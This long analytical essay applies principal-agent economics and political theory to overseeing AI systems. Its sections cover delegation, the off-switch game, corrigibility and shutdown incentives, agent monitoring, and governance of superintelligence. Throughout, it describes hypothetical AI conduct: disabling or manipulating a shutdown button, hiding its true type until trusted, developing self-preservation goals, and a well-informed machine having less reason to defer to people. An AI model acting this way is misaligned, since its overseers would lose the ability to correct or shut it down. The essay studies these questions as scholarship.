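The manager might prefer to keep the decision and ask the engineer what he knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows how much information is lost this way. If she took his figure at face value, he would add *b* to it, and if she subtracted *b*, he would add more. He therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, but he can credibly report a range. With a bias of 0.1, he can tell her whether θ is above or below 0.3, and she responds by spending 0.65 or 0.15. When θ is exactly 0.3, he wants to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so he has no reason to lie when θ is higher or lower. Once his bias reaches 0.25, he can't credibly tell her anything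 about θ.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein found that a principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. The table shows the manager's expected loss in thousandths. The advice column assumes that she and the engineer settle on the most informative reports that remain credible. In the last column, she lets him decide but caps his spending at 1 − *b*.

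| Engineer's bias *b* | Manager decides alone | Manager asks for advice | Manager delegates | Manager delegates with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.3 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 83.3 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.20 | 83.3 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 29.3 |
| 0.27 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 46.7 |
| 0.35 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 122.5 | 65.3 |

In this example, the manager does better by delegating than by asking for advice whenever the advice would be of any use. If she keeps the final decision, she gets less information, because the engineer slants his reports to influence her. Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This raises a problem for the common proposal that AI systems should recommend and people should approve, though the result assumes that the agent acts strategically and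 that the principal knows the size of the agent's bias.

The cap makes delegation worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5 instead of 0.29, and the manager can enforce it without knowing θ. Economists call the study of such limits optimal delegation. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, note that the equivalent for AI is to restrict the set of actions the system can take. They add that the economic models assume the restriction holds, so the models don't show whether a capable system would get around it.

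### Formal and real authority

The manager may keep her right to decide while the engineer makes the actual decisions. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is the effective power over what is decided. In their model, the manager works out the best option herself with probability *E*, and the engineer does so with probability *e*. If she knows the best option, she chooses it. If she doesn't, she approves whatever he proposes, because an option picked blindly could be disastrous. He therefore makes the decision in practice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

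If *E* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.8, the engineer decides 40% of the time. If harder work lowers *E* to 0.01 and better tools raise *e* to 0.99, he decides 98% of the time, even though the bank's rules haven't changed and she still signs every form.

Whether this hurts her depends on how often the option he likes also suits her. If α is that probability, and a good result for her counts as 1 and any other as 0, her expected result is *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. When α is 0.9, the change in the example raises her expected result from 0.86 to 0.89, even though she now decides almost nothing. When α is 0.5, the same change lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50. As the knowledge gap widens, her own judgement protects her less, and her result comes to depend almost entirely on how well his preferences match hers.

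Aghion and Tirole also found a benefit in giving subordinates real authority, since an agent who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to look for good options. A superior may even take on too much work in order to commit herself not to interfere. The benefit is less clear for machines, whose effort need not fall when people overrule them.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reversed the delegation question in *The Off-Switch Game*, asking when a machine would do well to leave the final decision to a person. The machine can carry out an action, do nothing, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. It tries to produce what the human wants but is unsure what that is. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she stops bad actions and allows good ones.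 A machine that is uncertain about people's wishes therefore has a reason not to disable its off-switch, even if nobody has taught it to value obedience.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. Given everything the machine knows, the action is bad with probability *q*, and the human misjudges it with probability *p*. The expected results are:

Acting: 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10(1 − 2*q*)

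Deferring: 10(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) − 10*qp* = 10(1 − *q* − *p*)

Deferring is at least as good as acting only if the human's error rate, *p*, is at most the chance that the action is bad, *q*. It also beats doing nothing as long as *p* + *q* is less than 1. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and the human is wrong 5% of the time. If the machine estimates a 20% chance that an action is bad, acting is worth 6 and deferring 7.5. If it then learns more and the chance falls to 1%, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4. The better-informed machine has less reason to defer, even though the human's judgment is as good as before.

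The delegation threshold and the game both favour letting the machine decide when the knowledge gap is wide enough, though a different party does the calculation in each. If the machine's estimates are right, the human gets better results when it ignores her. But *q* is the machine's own estimate. If it believes the risk is 1% when the true figure is 20%, it skips a check that would have been worth 1.5 per action, and the human may have no way of telling an overconfident machine from a well-informed one. The game also assumes that the machine is trying to give her what she wants, and a machine with a different goal would not have the same reason to wait for her.

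Assuming equal gains and losses often understates the case for deference. If a bad action loses 1,000 while a good one still gains 10, the same fallible human is worth consulting unless *q*, the probability that the action is bad, is below about 1 in 1,900. A well-informed machine therefore has reason to defer on dangerous actions long after it no longer has reason to defer on routine ones, provided it recognises which actions are dangerous and shares the human's view of how bad the loss would be.

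### Corrigibility

A corrigible system accepts correction, including changes to its goals and being switched off. Corrigibility researchers want a system to do this even when it calculates that the human is wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They want a system that shuts down when somebody presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, does not manipulate its programmers, and ensures that any new systems it builds behave the same way.

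A simple reward for shutting down does not remove a system's incentive to influence whether people switch it off. Suppose a system's expected reward is 10 from finishing its task and 0 if people switch it off. It gains by disabling the shutdown button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, it gains by pressing the button itself or by alarming people until they press it. One proposal, utility indifference, sets the shutdown reward to exactly what the system would have expected had nobody pressed the button, in this case 10, so the system no longer gains by influencing the decision.

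A system that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to maintain it or to ensure that the systems it builds will obey it. It would not make even a trivial effort to repair a loose wire or warn its operators about one. The compensation that makes the system indifferent also has to match its expectations exactly, because any error brings back a motive to press the button or to block it. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and concluded that nobody had shown any of them to meet all the requirements.

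Even perfect corrigibility would not prevent people's own mistakes. In the earlier example, a machine with a true error rate of 1% gives up 0.4 per action by deferring. The human has to accept that loss as protection against the machine being less reliable. If gains and losses are equal and the machine's true error rate is either 1% or 20%, having it defer is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of the 20% rate is above roughly 21%. That threshold is much lower when bad actions are far more harmful. A corrigible system also obeys whoever controls the button, so its safety depends on who that is.

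### Which remedies work on AI agents

An employment contract can't list everything an employee should avoid. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that economists' and lawyers' work on such incomplete contracts can help explain why AI systems do things their designers did not want. Their central point is that human contracts work because law and custom fill the gaps. If a bank tells an engineer to speed up payments, it doesn't have to tell him to leave the fraud checks in place, because both he and a court would treat that as part of the job. An AI system trained on a stated objective doesn't automatically get these unstated terms. Modern language models have learned a great deal about human custom from text, which reduces the problem, but they can know a rule and still not follow it.

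Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that the remedies transfer to AI agents. Incentive pay relies on self-interest, and an AI agent may not care about money. Designers could try to make it care, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, for instance when a customer service agent gets a question unlike those in its training data. That argument weakens as systems become more capable. For an agent far more capable than its principal, motivation is likely to be the more serious concern.

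Kolt expects monitoring to suffer because AI agents can act at superhuman speed and scale and in surprising ways. He considers AI monitors promising but risky, since they could have the same faults as the agents they watch, and people who trusted them would check less. Fines and imprisonment would not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom, and one that did value its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Dismissal seems to transfer most easily to AI agents, but Kolt notes that shutting an agent down may be too expensive once important work depends on it.

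AI agents can create subagents to help with a task, which further complicates delegation. Under the common law, an agent may usually appoint another agent only if the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach her. Kolt asks whether subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human. If they report only to the agent, the human sees one summary of several summaries, as a firm's board does.

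Developers can build AI agents to keep detailed records of everything they do, which human employees seldom tolerate. Kolt also proposes placing liability on the people and companies that design, operate and use AI agents. This applies the old remedies to parties that do respond to money and reputation. Liability gives developers a reason to build safer agents, but they still need to know how to build them.

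Rauba and colleagues are more confident, and argue that economists already have the right tools in mechanism design. This is the study of how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. They treat an AI agent that covertly pursues its own ends during a task as a case of hidden action. They treat an agent that behaves well until people trust it, then misbehaves, as a case of hidden information, because it conceals what type of agent it is. They attribute the agent's private information to its limited working memory, computations nobody can interpret, and reasoning it may not report faithfully. They also observe that monitoring becomes impractical once checking the work takes longer than doing it.

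Their description of a mechanism helps to show which parts transfer. It consists of a decision rule, which limits what can happen, and a transfer rule, which hands out rewards and penalties. The payoff of agent *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(*x*, θᵢ) + *m*ᵢ

where *x* is the outcome, θᵢ is the agent's private type and *m*ᵢ is the transfer. The decision rule can constrain an agent whatever it wants, as the spending cap does. The transfer rule works only if the designer knows what the agent values and can supply or withhold it. That is the very thing people do not know about a system whose goals emerged unplanned during training.

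Rauba and colleagues point to these same two routes, limiting outcomes and designing incentives, in answer to the objection that equally good mechanisms may not exist for AI. They present no mechanism that works on a language model, and their research agenda lists designing one as an open question. They also hold that custom reward signals in training are not enough, because these have not stopped models from developing self-preservation goals. They therefore make a stronger case for using the vocabulary of economics than for expecting its remedies to work. Screening is especially difficult when the candidate is more skilled than the examiner, because a capable agent can easily imitate good behaviour.

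### Do the models cover far more capable agents?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks existing theory is reassuring. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, and some seek influence for its own sake until people lose control. Hanson read this as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains that agents make because their principals can't see everything they know and do. He accepted that rents would probably grow as AI does more, but roughly in proportion to the value of the work. He knew of nothing in the literature to suggest that smarter agents leave their principals worse off overall.

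Hanson argued that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. His list of conditions that make agency problems harder includes hidden actions, noisy information about results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate, but not intelligence. His example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable ministers, and he suspected the opposite. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

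Carlier and Davidson replied that Christiano's scenario does not need unusual rents. Christiano told them that ordinary rents could gradually make AI systems rich and influential, and that people would suffer later if there were a conflict or if they cared about their share of influence over the future. Principal-agent models stop when the task is complete, so they leave out such later harm. For example, if an employee saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent.

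A system may find a harmful way of achieving its goal that its designers never thought of. Nearly all principal-agent models exclude this danger by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett said that a model without this assumption is easy to write. In such a model, a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide levels, and knows only one way to achieve them, could end up rewarding an agent for lowering them through a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Economists have paid this result little attention because it follows so directly from the assumptions. Garrett warned against reading the literature as proof that such incentives cannot arise.

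Carlier and Davidson then searched extensively for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and spoke with several contract theorists. They found two papers. Hanson responded that such models existed and did not show huge rents. A reader who checked his references found models in which the agent was the less rational party, or in which both were equally limited. Hanson also argued that principals in ordinary working life constantly face things they haven't thought of, so economists would have had every reason to model this if their usual models explained working life badly. He thought that anyone who believes such models would add something should build them.

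Hanson is right that knowledge alone doesn't ruin a principal. In the delegation model, the manager never does worse than she would alone, because she can refuse to delegate. That result depends on her knowing the engineer's bias, having thought of everything he might do, and being able to take the decision back. Hanson's argument assumes that both parties are perfectly rational, so the agent has more facts but never thinks of a strategy that would surprise the principal. The models therefore cover agents who know more than the principal, but mostly leave out agents who reason better or have more strategic skill. This limits what the models can show in either direction, and Carlier and Davidson do not claim that models of such agents would prove Christiano right.

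The dispute is also about enforcement. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*..., argued that Hanson's case depends entirely on institutions or rivals preventing AI systems from abusing their power. The young monarch is safe with clever ministers partly because other people can punish the ministers. Carlier and Davidson accept that most models assume enforceable contracts, but they think people would soon notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI systems and would stop using those systems. This could fail in cases like the bank that cannot open in the morning without its system, where people might notice the problem but depend on the system too much to stop using it.

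Competition might help. Carlier and Davidson point out that a principal who can auction a task among several otherwise identical agents can choose the one that demands the smallest rent, and AI systems are easy to copy and replace. But Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes agency problems harder, and copies of one system may be unusually good at coordinating. It's unclear which effect would be larger.

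### Trusting an agent with one task or with all of them

Herrmann and colleagues provide a framework that treats the agent's knowledge and aims as uncertain. They add a third factor, the agent's reach, meaning the actions and opportunities available to it. Their main result separates universal delegation, in which the principal is willing to hand over any decision, from delegation in a particular context.

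When principal and agent share the same aims, universal delegation is rational only if the principal totally trusts the agent's beliefs, a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from Dorst and colleagues (2021). In symbols,

E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*. E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself.

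The condition for delegating is stricter when the principal's and the agent's aims may differ. Under some technical assumptions, including that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, the principal can rationally delegate every decision only if the agent shares every preference between two actions that she would have after learning those beliefs and aims. A large advantage in knowledge does not relax this requirement, because in some possible decisions the options differ mainly on the point where the two parties disagree, and the agent's knowledge does not help there.

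Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who puts the chance of rain at 50% and will be offered a bet on it at a price she does not yet know. Her forecaster is too cautious. It always rains when he puts the chance at 60%, and never when he puts it at 40%. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting him decide as by relying on her own estimate. But she would sometimes disagree with his decision if she knew his forecast. When he puts the chance at 60%, he turns down a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains, while she would want to take it.

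Alignment can still decide the matter within one context. In another of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. By always opening it, she gets 2 on average. Bob has better information, because he can first rule out one of the wrong values. If he shared her aims, delegating to him would give her about 2.33. But Bob values each prize either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal probability, and this brings her average down to about 1.92. She should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues report a wider gap between the two choices because their total omits two of the cases in which Bob wins something for her.)

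An agent's access to more options can change whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67, and the agent has access to those three and two more, with average values of 2.5 and 5. If each is given one of their boxes at random and opens it unless its average value is negative, Alice gets about 0.67 on average and the agent gets 1.9. The agent could keep 1.2 of this and Alice would still do slightly better by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent that tried to minimise her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than her best. But access to more options can also make delegation much worse, since a capable agent may have harmful options that Alice lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation.

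These results assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and choose whatever they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not behave this way, and expect opaque systems to make the problem harder. The principal also has to estimate which decisions the agent will face, which is difficult when the agent's abilities change them. She could learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results, but Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

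Their result supports granting authority for specific tasks over handing it over generally, provided the agent stays within the task for which the principal judged it. But a firm or society that delegates one task after another, judging each separately, may meet the conditions for delegation each time and still end up close to universal delegation, for which the conditions are far stricter.

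## Human institutions in which the governed know more than those who govern

Economic models of delegation mostly leave out the courts, newspapers and rival experts available to a real principal. People have used all three for centuries to manage officials, executives and professionals who know more than they do. Prominent AI researchers publicly disagree about whether that experience applies to AI.

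### The dispute over precedent

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, often asks for examples in which "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing". The journalist Alex Kantrowitz answered "Zero" in an interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. But Fortune (2025) quoted Hinton in August as saying that the only model people have is "a mother being controlled by her baby", and he repeated this to Zhao (2025) in December. He wants developers to give AI systems something like a mother's care for her child instead of trying to dominate them.

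Hinton's one precedent for a less capable party controlling a more capable one is a baby and its mother. A baby gets fed by crying, but it can't check its mother's work or replace her, and she decides when it sees a doctor. It depends almost entirely on her wanting what is good for it. Hinton accepts this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". His precedent is therefore a case of goal alignment and offers little support for hierarchical control.

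Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that "political, business, and military leaders have staff and advisors who are often smarter", and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compared scientists and their future AI systems to a PhD adviser and a student. Even if the systems are better at research, he said, "we will still be their boss". He noted that a PhD student, unlike an AI system, is supposed to become independent in the end.

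An adviser judging a brilliant student usually has outside help. LeCun described industrial laboratories where ideas rose through the hierarchy and looked amazing because nobody had challenged them, and he said publication and peer review stop scientists from fooling themselves. The boss in his example can rely on outsiders who are about as able as the staff.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng also expects help from outsiders, in his case other AI systems. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he described cheap AI as "an army of smart, well-informed staff" that anyone could hire. He also roughly estimated the risk that AI wipes out humanity within 100 years. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue at under 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it at under 1%, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at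 under 1%. These multiply to one in ten million. He called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The second figure matters most here because it depends on the other systems being able and willing to catch the rogue one. If they shared its faults and missed it half the time, the estimated risk would be 50 times higher.

Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, answers Hinton with larger examples. States and big corporations can do things that no individual can, and people still steer them, if imperfectly. But he adds that a small number of people can steer such a body only by getting a similarly powerful one to reward or punish it, as when states impose sanctions or the European Union legislates against social media companies.

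None of these precedents involves a party that is ahead in speed, reasoning and strategic skill at once. Clever staff are usually ahead of their boss only within a specialism. A corporation has more knowledge and power than any of its critics, but it can decide only as fast as its people can meet, and its employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Hinton's doubts are strongest when the gap in capability is very wide, and LeCun's examples all involve narrow gaps, so both could be right. The human cases are still useful because they show which remedies work when the gap is narrow.

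### Ministers, shareholders and legislatures

The German sociologist Max Weber thought the gap in knowledge between rulers and their officials was already a problem in his own time. In *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920, he described the political master who faces trained officials as a "dilettante" facing an "expert", whether the master was a monarch, a parliament or a whole people. One of his examples was Frederick the Great of Prussia, who kept his formal authority but whose decrees against serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber added that officials widen their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

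Weber still thought control was possible. In 1918 he urged that the German parliament be given a right of inquiry and cross-examine experts under oath, with the officials concerned in the room. He also thought that private businesses could know more about their own affairs than officials did. Both points depend on finding someone other than the officials who knows the subject.

He also noticed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone. An enemy who occupies a country needs to change only the top officials, and the rest carry on. Officials who evade a minister's orders are therefore seldom trying to replace him, which limits the damage they do. But their obedience protects the public only as long as the right people are in charge.

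Shareholders are in a weaker position than ministers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means worked out who controlled the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. In 44% of them, holding 58% of the group's wealth, ownership was so scattered that the managers were in control. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1% of its stock. Berle and Means inferred control mainly from shareholdings, so their figures do not measure how often managers abused that control.

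Besides knowing less than the managers, each shareholder has little reason to find out more. Suppose an investigation would cost $10,000 and save the company $1 million. A shareholder with 0.3% of the stock would gain only $3,000, so she doesn't investigate, even though the owners as a group would make a large profit. Users of a popular AI system are in a similar position, since each would do all the work of checking it and receive a tiny part of the benefit. The economist Henry Manne pointed out in 1965 that hostile takeovers partly solve this problem for companies. If bad management lowers the share price, someone can buy a controlling stake cheaply and dismiss the managers. This works only if the share price reflects how well the managers are doing.

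Legislatures delegate to bodies that have more expertise than they do, with mixed success. Central banks are among the better cases. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that central banks publish minutes, that their heads testify to legislators, and that politicians choose who runs them. Legislators have staff economists to help them follow the testimony, and they can see whether inflation is on target. In most countries a separate statistical office measures inflation, so the bank doesn't produce the figures used to judge it.

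Courts are harder for legislators to judge, since few legislators could write a good appellate opinion. But judges must publish their reasons, higher courts with equally trained judges can overturn their rulings, and a legislature that dislikes how a court has read a statute can usually rewrite the statute. Judges also control no troops or public money. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788, in the *Federalist* essays on the American constitution, that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive to carry out their rulings.

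Intelligence agencies are the worst case, because secrecy shuts out most of the people who might notice a problem. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". In June, documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Wyden already knew this from classified briefings but was not allowed to say so in public. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, so oversight eventually worked, but only after an insider had broken the law.

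### What expert agents take

Economists have measured how much experts gain at their clients' expense in some everyday markets, including estate agency. An agent who sells a client's house receives only a small part of any increase in price, but one who sells his own house keeps nearly all of it. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared the two situations in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), using almost 100,000 house sales in the Chicago area, about 3,300 of which involved agents' own homes. After they adjusted for the houses' recorded features and locations, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more than clients' houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

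On a $200,000 house, 3.7% is $7,400. If the agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price, holding out for that extra money earns him $111 for more than a week of extra viewings and phone calls, so he does better by telling his client to accept the first decent offer.

Agents may own nicer houses in ways the data did not record, which would explain the higher price but not the longer wait, since attractive houses tend to sell quickly. Levitt and Syverson also found larger differences where agents had a bigger informational advantage over their clients. This gives some support to the worry that losses grow with the knowledge gap, although they studied only gaps between ordinary homeowners and ordinary estate agents.

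A house seller learns the sale price and can compare it with what the neighbours got, but a dental patient may never find out whether he needed a filling. Economists call services like dentistry credence goods. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich for *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), and 28% recommended treatment. The researchers varied how well informed and how well off the patient appeared. Dentists with spare capacity recommended unnecessary treatment more often. Appearing better informed did not significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations, and neither did having more dentists nearby.

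Some of those dentists may have honestly disagreed about the tooth, but the effect of spare capacity suggests money influenced others. The study used one patient with one condition in one city, so the 28% is not a general rate of dishonesty. Even so, more than 70% of the dentists gave up a fee they could probably have collected without being caught.

Both studies fit Robin Hanson's view that better-informed agents usually make only modest extra gains. But the agents in these studies have ordinary human aims and abilities. An estate agent wants a quick commission and does not plan to take over his client's affairs, and a dentist cannot anticipate everything that a patient, an insurer and a licensing board might do.

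### What keeps these arrangements working

Rival experts are the most obvious protection, since a patient can take his X-ray to another dentist. The Zurich result suggests that having rivals nearby is not enough if patients rarely consult them. A patient also learns little from a second opinion if the second dentist trained under the first or expects referrals from him.

Complaints let people control experts who know far more than they do. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), answering critics who thought the US Congress neglected to supervise federal agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Fire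 alarms take Congress less effort and direct its attention to cases that somebody cares about. A legislator can respond to an airline that has lost money because of a bad safety rule without understanding aircraft engineering.

But a fire alarm works only if the people affected notice the harm and can trace it to its source. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups behind it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Harm from private companies can also be hard to notice or trace, even without official secrecy. Ng told the Senate that many of the problems with social media came to light through whistleblowers, investigative journalism, academic studies and luck. He added that for years even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware that its recommendation algorithm amplified hateful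 content. He proposed giving agencies, academics and journalists access to data from the largest platforms.

The possibility of dismissal strengthens both protections, because a complaint or an unfavorable second opinion matters more to someone who could lose his job over it. Law and custom, which fill the gaps in contracts, also restrain officials before anyone considers dismissing them, partly because officials fear disgrace as well as prison. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. In the story, which is partly legend, he dealt with a military emergency within sixteen days and resigned at once, although he could have held office for six months. Modern governments have been slower to give up emergency powers.

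Experts also depend on other people's cooperation. A general who wants to seize power needs officers who will pass on the order and soldiers who will obey it, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. Large abuses usually require many participants, which is why secret programmes leak. This dependence restrains experts even when nobody at the top understands their work.

These protections depend on different facts about human experts, so AI affects each one differently. The table covers an AI system of roughly human ability, many copies of that system, and a system that outperforms every human expert.

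| Protection | AI of human ability | Many copies of it | AI that outperforms every expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival experts | Works, because people can check the output | Copies don't count as second opinions | Human rivals can't judge the hardest work, so rivals must be other AI systems |
| Complaints | Work when people can trace the harm | One fault harms many people at once, so it is easier to notice but does more damage | Work for harms that people feel, but not for hidden or delayed ones |
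| Dismissal | Works, because the operator can withdraw the system | The operator has to withdraw every copy | Fails if nobody else can do the work |
| Law and norms | Partly work, since the system may know the rules but has no career to lose | A disregard for one rule recurs in every copy | Uncertain, since a more capable system understands the rules better but also finds more ways round them |
| Need of other people | Works, because one system still needs colleagues | Largely disappears for digital work | Remains only for physical work and for powers that people have kept |

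Copying probably weakens these protections more than intelligence alone does. A department of a thousand officials contains people with different consciences, ambitions and grudges, one of whom may talk to a journalist, while a thousand copies of one AI system may include no dissenters. But copying also helps the overseer. A developer can test how a copy of the system reacts to a thousand different bribes, which a ministry can't do with an official before hiring him. The value of these tests depends on whether the system behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

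### Does government require comparable minds?

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, offers a general explanation of why human arrangements work. He argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption of cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly equal understanding. He finds this assumption in several theories that otherwise disagree. John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and accept the reasons behind it. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody, however benevolent, has unchecked power to interfere with them, so they must be able to recognise and contest arbitrary interference. Joseph Raz allows people to obey an authority whose reasoning they don't understand, as long as they can judge its track record.

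To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with limited public authority, such as the authority to check whether states comply with a treaty. People can override or dissolve it, and must reauthorise it periodically. He assumes it sincerely tries to carry out its mandate, so any failures he finds do not depend on a hostile machine. He then asks whether the arrangement meets six conditions.

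| Condition | What it asks | Problem with a superintelligent system | What a solution would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | People may be unable to follow the reasoning even with full access to it | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Overseers can't evaluate the explanations, and the system may avoid the penalties | Technical progress |
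| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and block its decisions? | The capability gap itself gives it unchecked power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Its better results are a constant argument for giving it more to do | Better institutional design |
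| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Everything depends on a single system | Better institutional design |

Rost counts the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning that they would persist however engineers built the system. He thinks institutional design could repair two of them, by having independent reviewers enforce the limits of the system's mandate and by replacing the single AI system with several that check each other. He leaves out the failures of accountability and corrigibility because better technology might solve them. Anyone mainly worried about losing control might rank accountability and corrigibility first, and Rost calls corrigibility the most important requirement.

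He is more concrete about how a mandate grows. Legislatures see good results in one area and vote to hand the system another. In a crisis, the system exceeds its powers, succeeds, and receives permission afterwards. Because public problems overlap, the system can also nearly always find a reason to act just outside its field. None of this requires bad intentions. A formal limit may also be weaker than it looks. In the EU, if national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review it but may then keep it. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, over a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal because, it said, governments did not support it, but it did not accept the parliaments' objection.

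The most original part of Rost's argument is that checks on an institution can fail together. If a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. But Rost argues that all these checks rely on somebody's ability to evaluate the bank's performance. If overseers lose that ability, they can't use any of the checks properly.

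Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in ten. If they fail independently, an abuse gets past all three one time in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the overseers don't understand what they are looking at, which makes all three checks fail. The chance that an abuse gets through rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times higher. A fourth check of the same kind would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the overseers' lack of understanding, which would make that check fail too.

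Rost's paper is a conceptual argument and contains no measurements. He considers the objection that democratic standards are bound to rule out a superintelligent governor, and replies that his conditions give varied results for existing institutions. That shows the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but the objection was about superintelligence. His reply also leaves a circularity in the argument. He calls a capability gap "radical" when it is wide enough to stop overseers from evaluating the agent independently, and then finds that oversight fails under a radical gap, which follows largely from the definition. Only evidence can settle how wide the gap has to be and whether any AI system has reached that point.

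The human cases also fit his thesis imperfectly. In his own example, the 2008 financial crisis, weaknesses in national supervision, capital rules and the monitoring of system-wide risk combined to make matters worse, even though everyone involved was human. Comparable minds therefore don't guarantee independent checks. Some checks, such as fire alarms, need very little comparability, since a person can report a harm without understanding the decision that caused it. Most citizens can't follow monetary policy, but they rely on economists, journalists and opposition politicians who can. Government therefore seems to need somebody trustworthy who understands the experts, rather than a whole public that does.

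AI advisers might fill that role. A legislature could ask one system to explain and criticise another's decisions, much as staff economists now help legislators question a central banker. This would help especially where the reasoning is hidden or long but still comprehensible. Rost distinguishes such opacity from incomprehensibility, and grants that if AI reasoning is only opaque, legitimacy becomes a technical problem. But the legislature would have to trust its adviser, which might share the other system's faults, as Kolt warned of AI monitors. Whether AI systems can reliably supervise other AI systems is an empirical question.

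Rost suggests addressing the problem of legitimacy by confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. The evidence on human experts supports this up to a point. Legislators can tell when inflation is too high, but a dental patient often can't tell whether he needed a filling. But Rost warns that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate and shape the figures people use to judge it. A central bank would be much harder to supervise if it also ran the statistical office.

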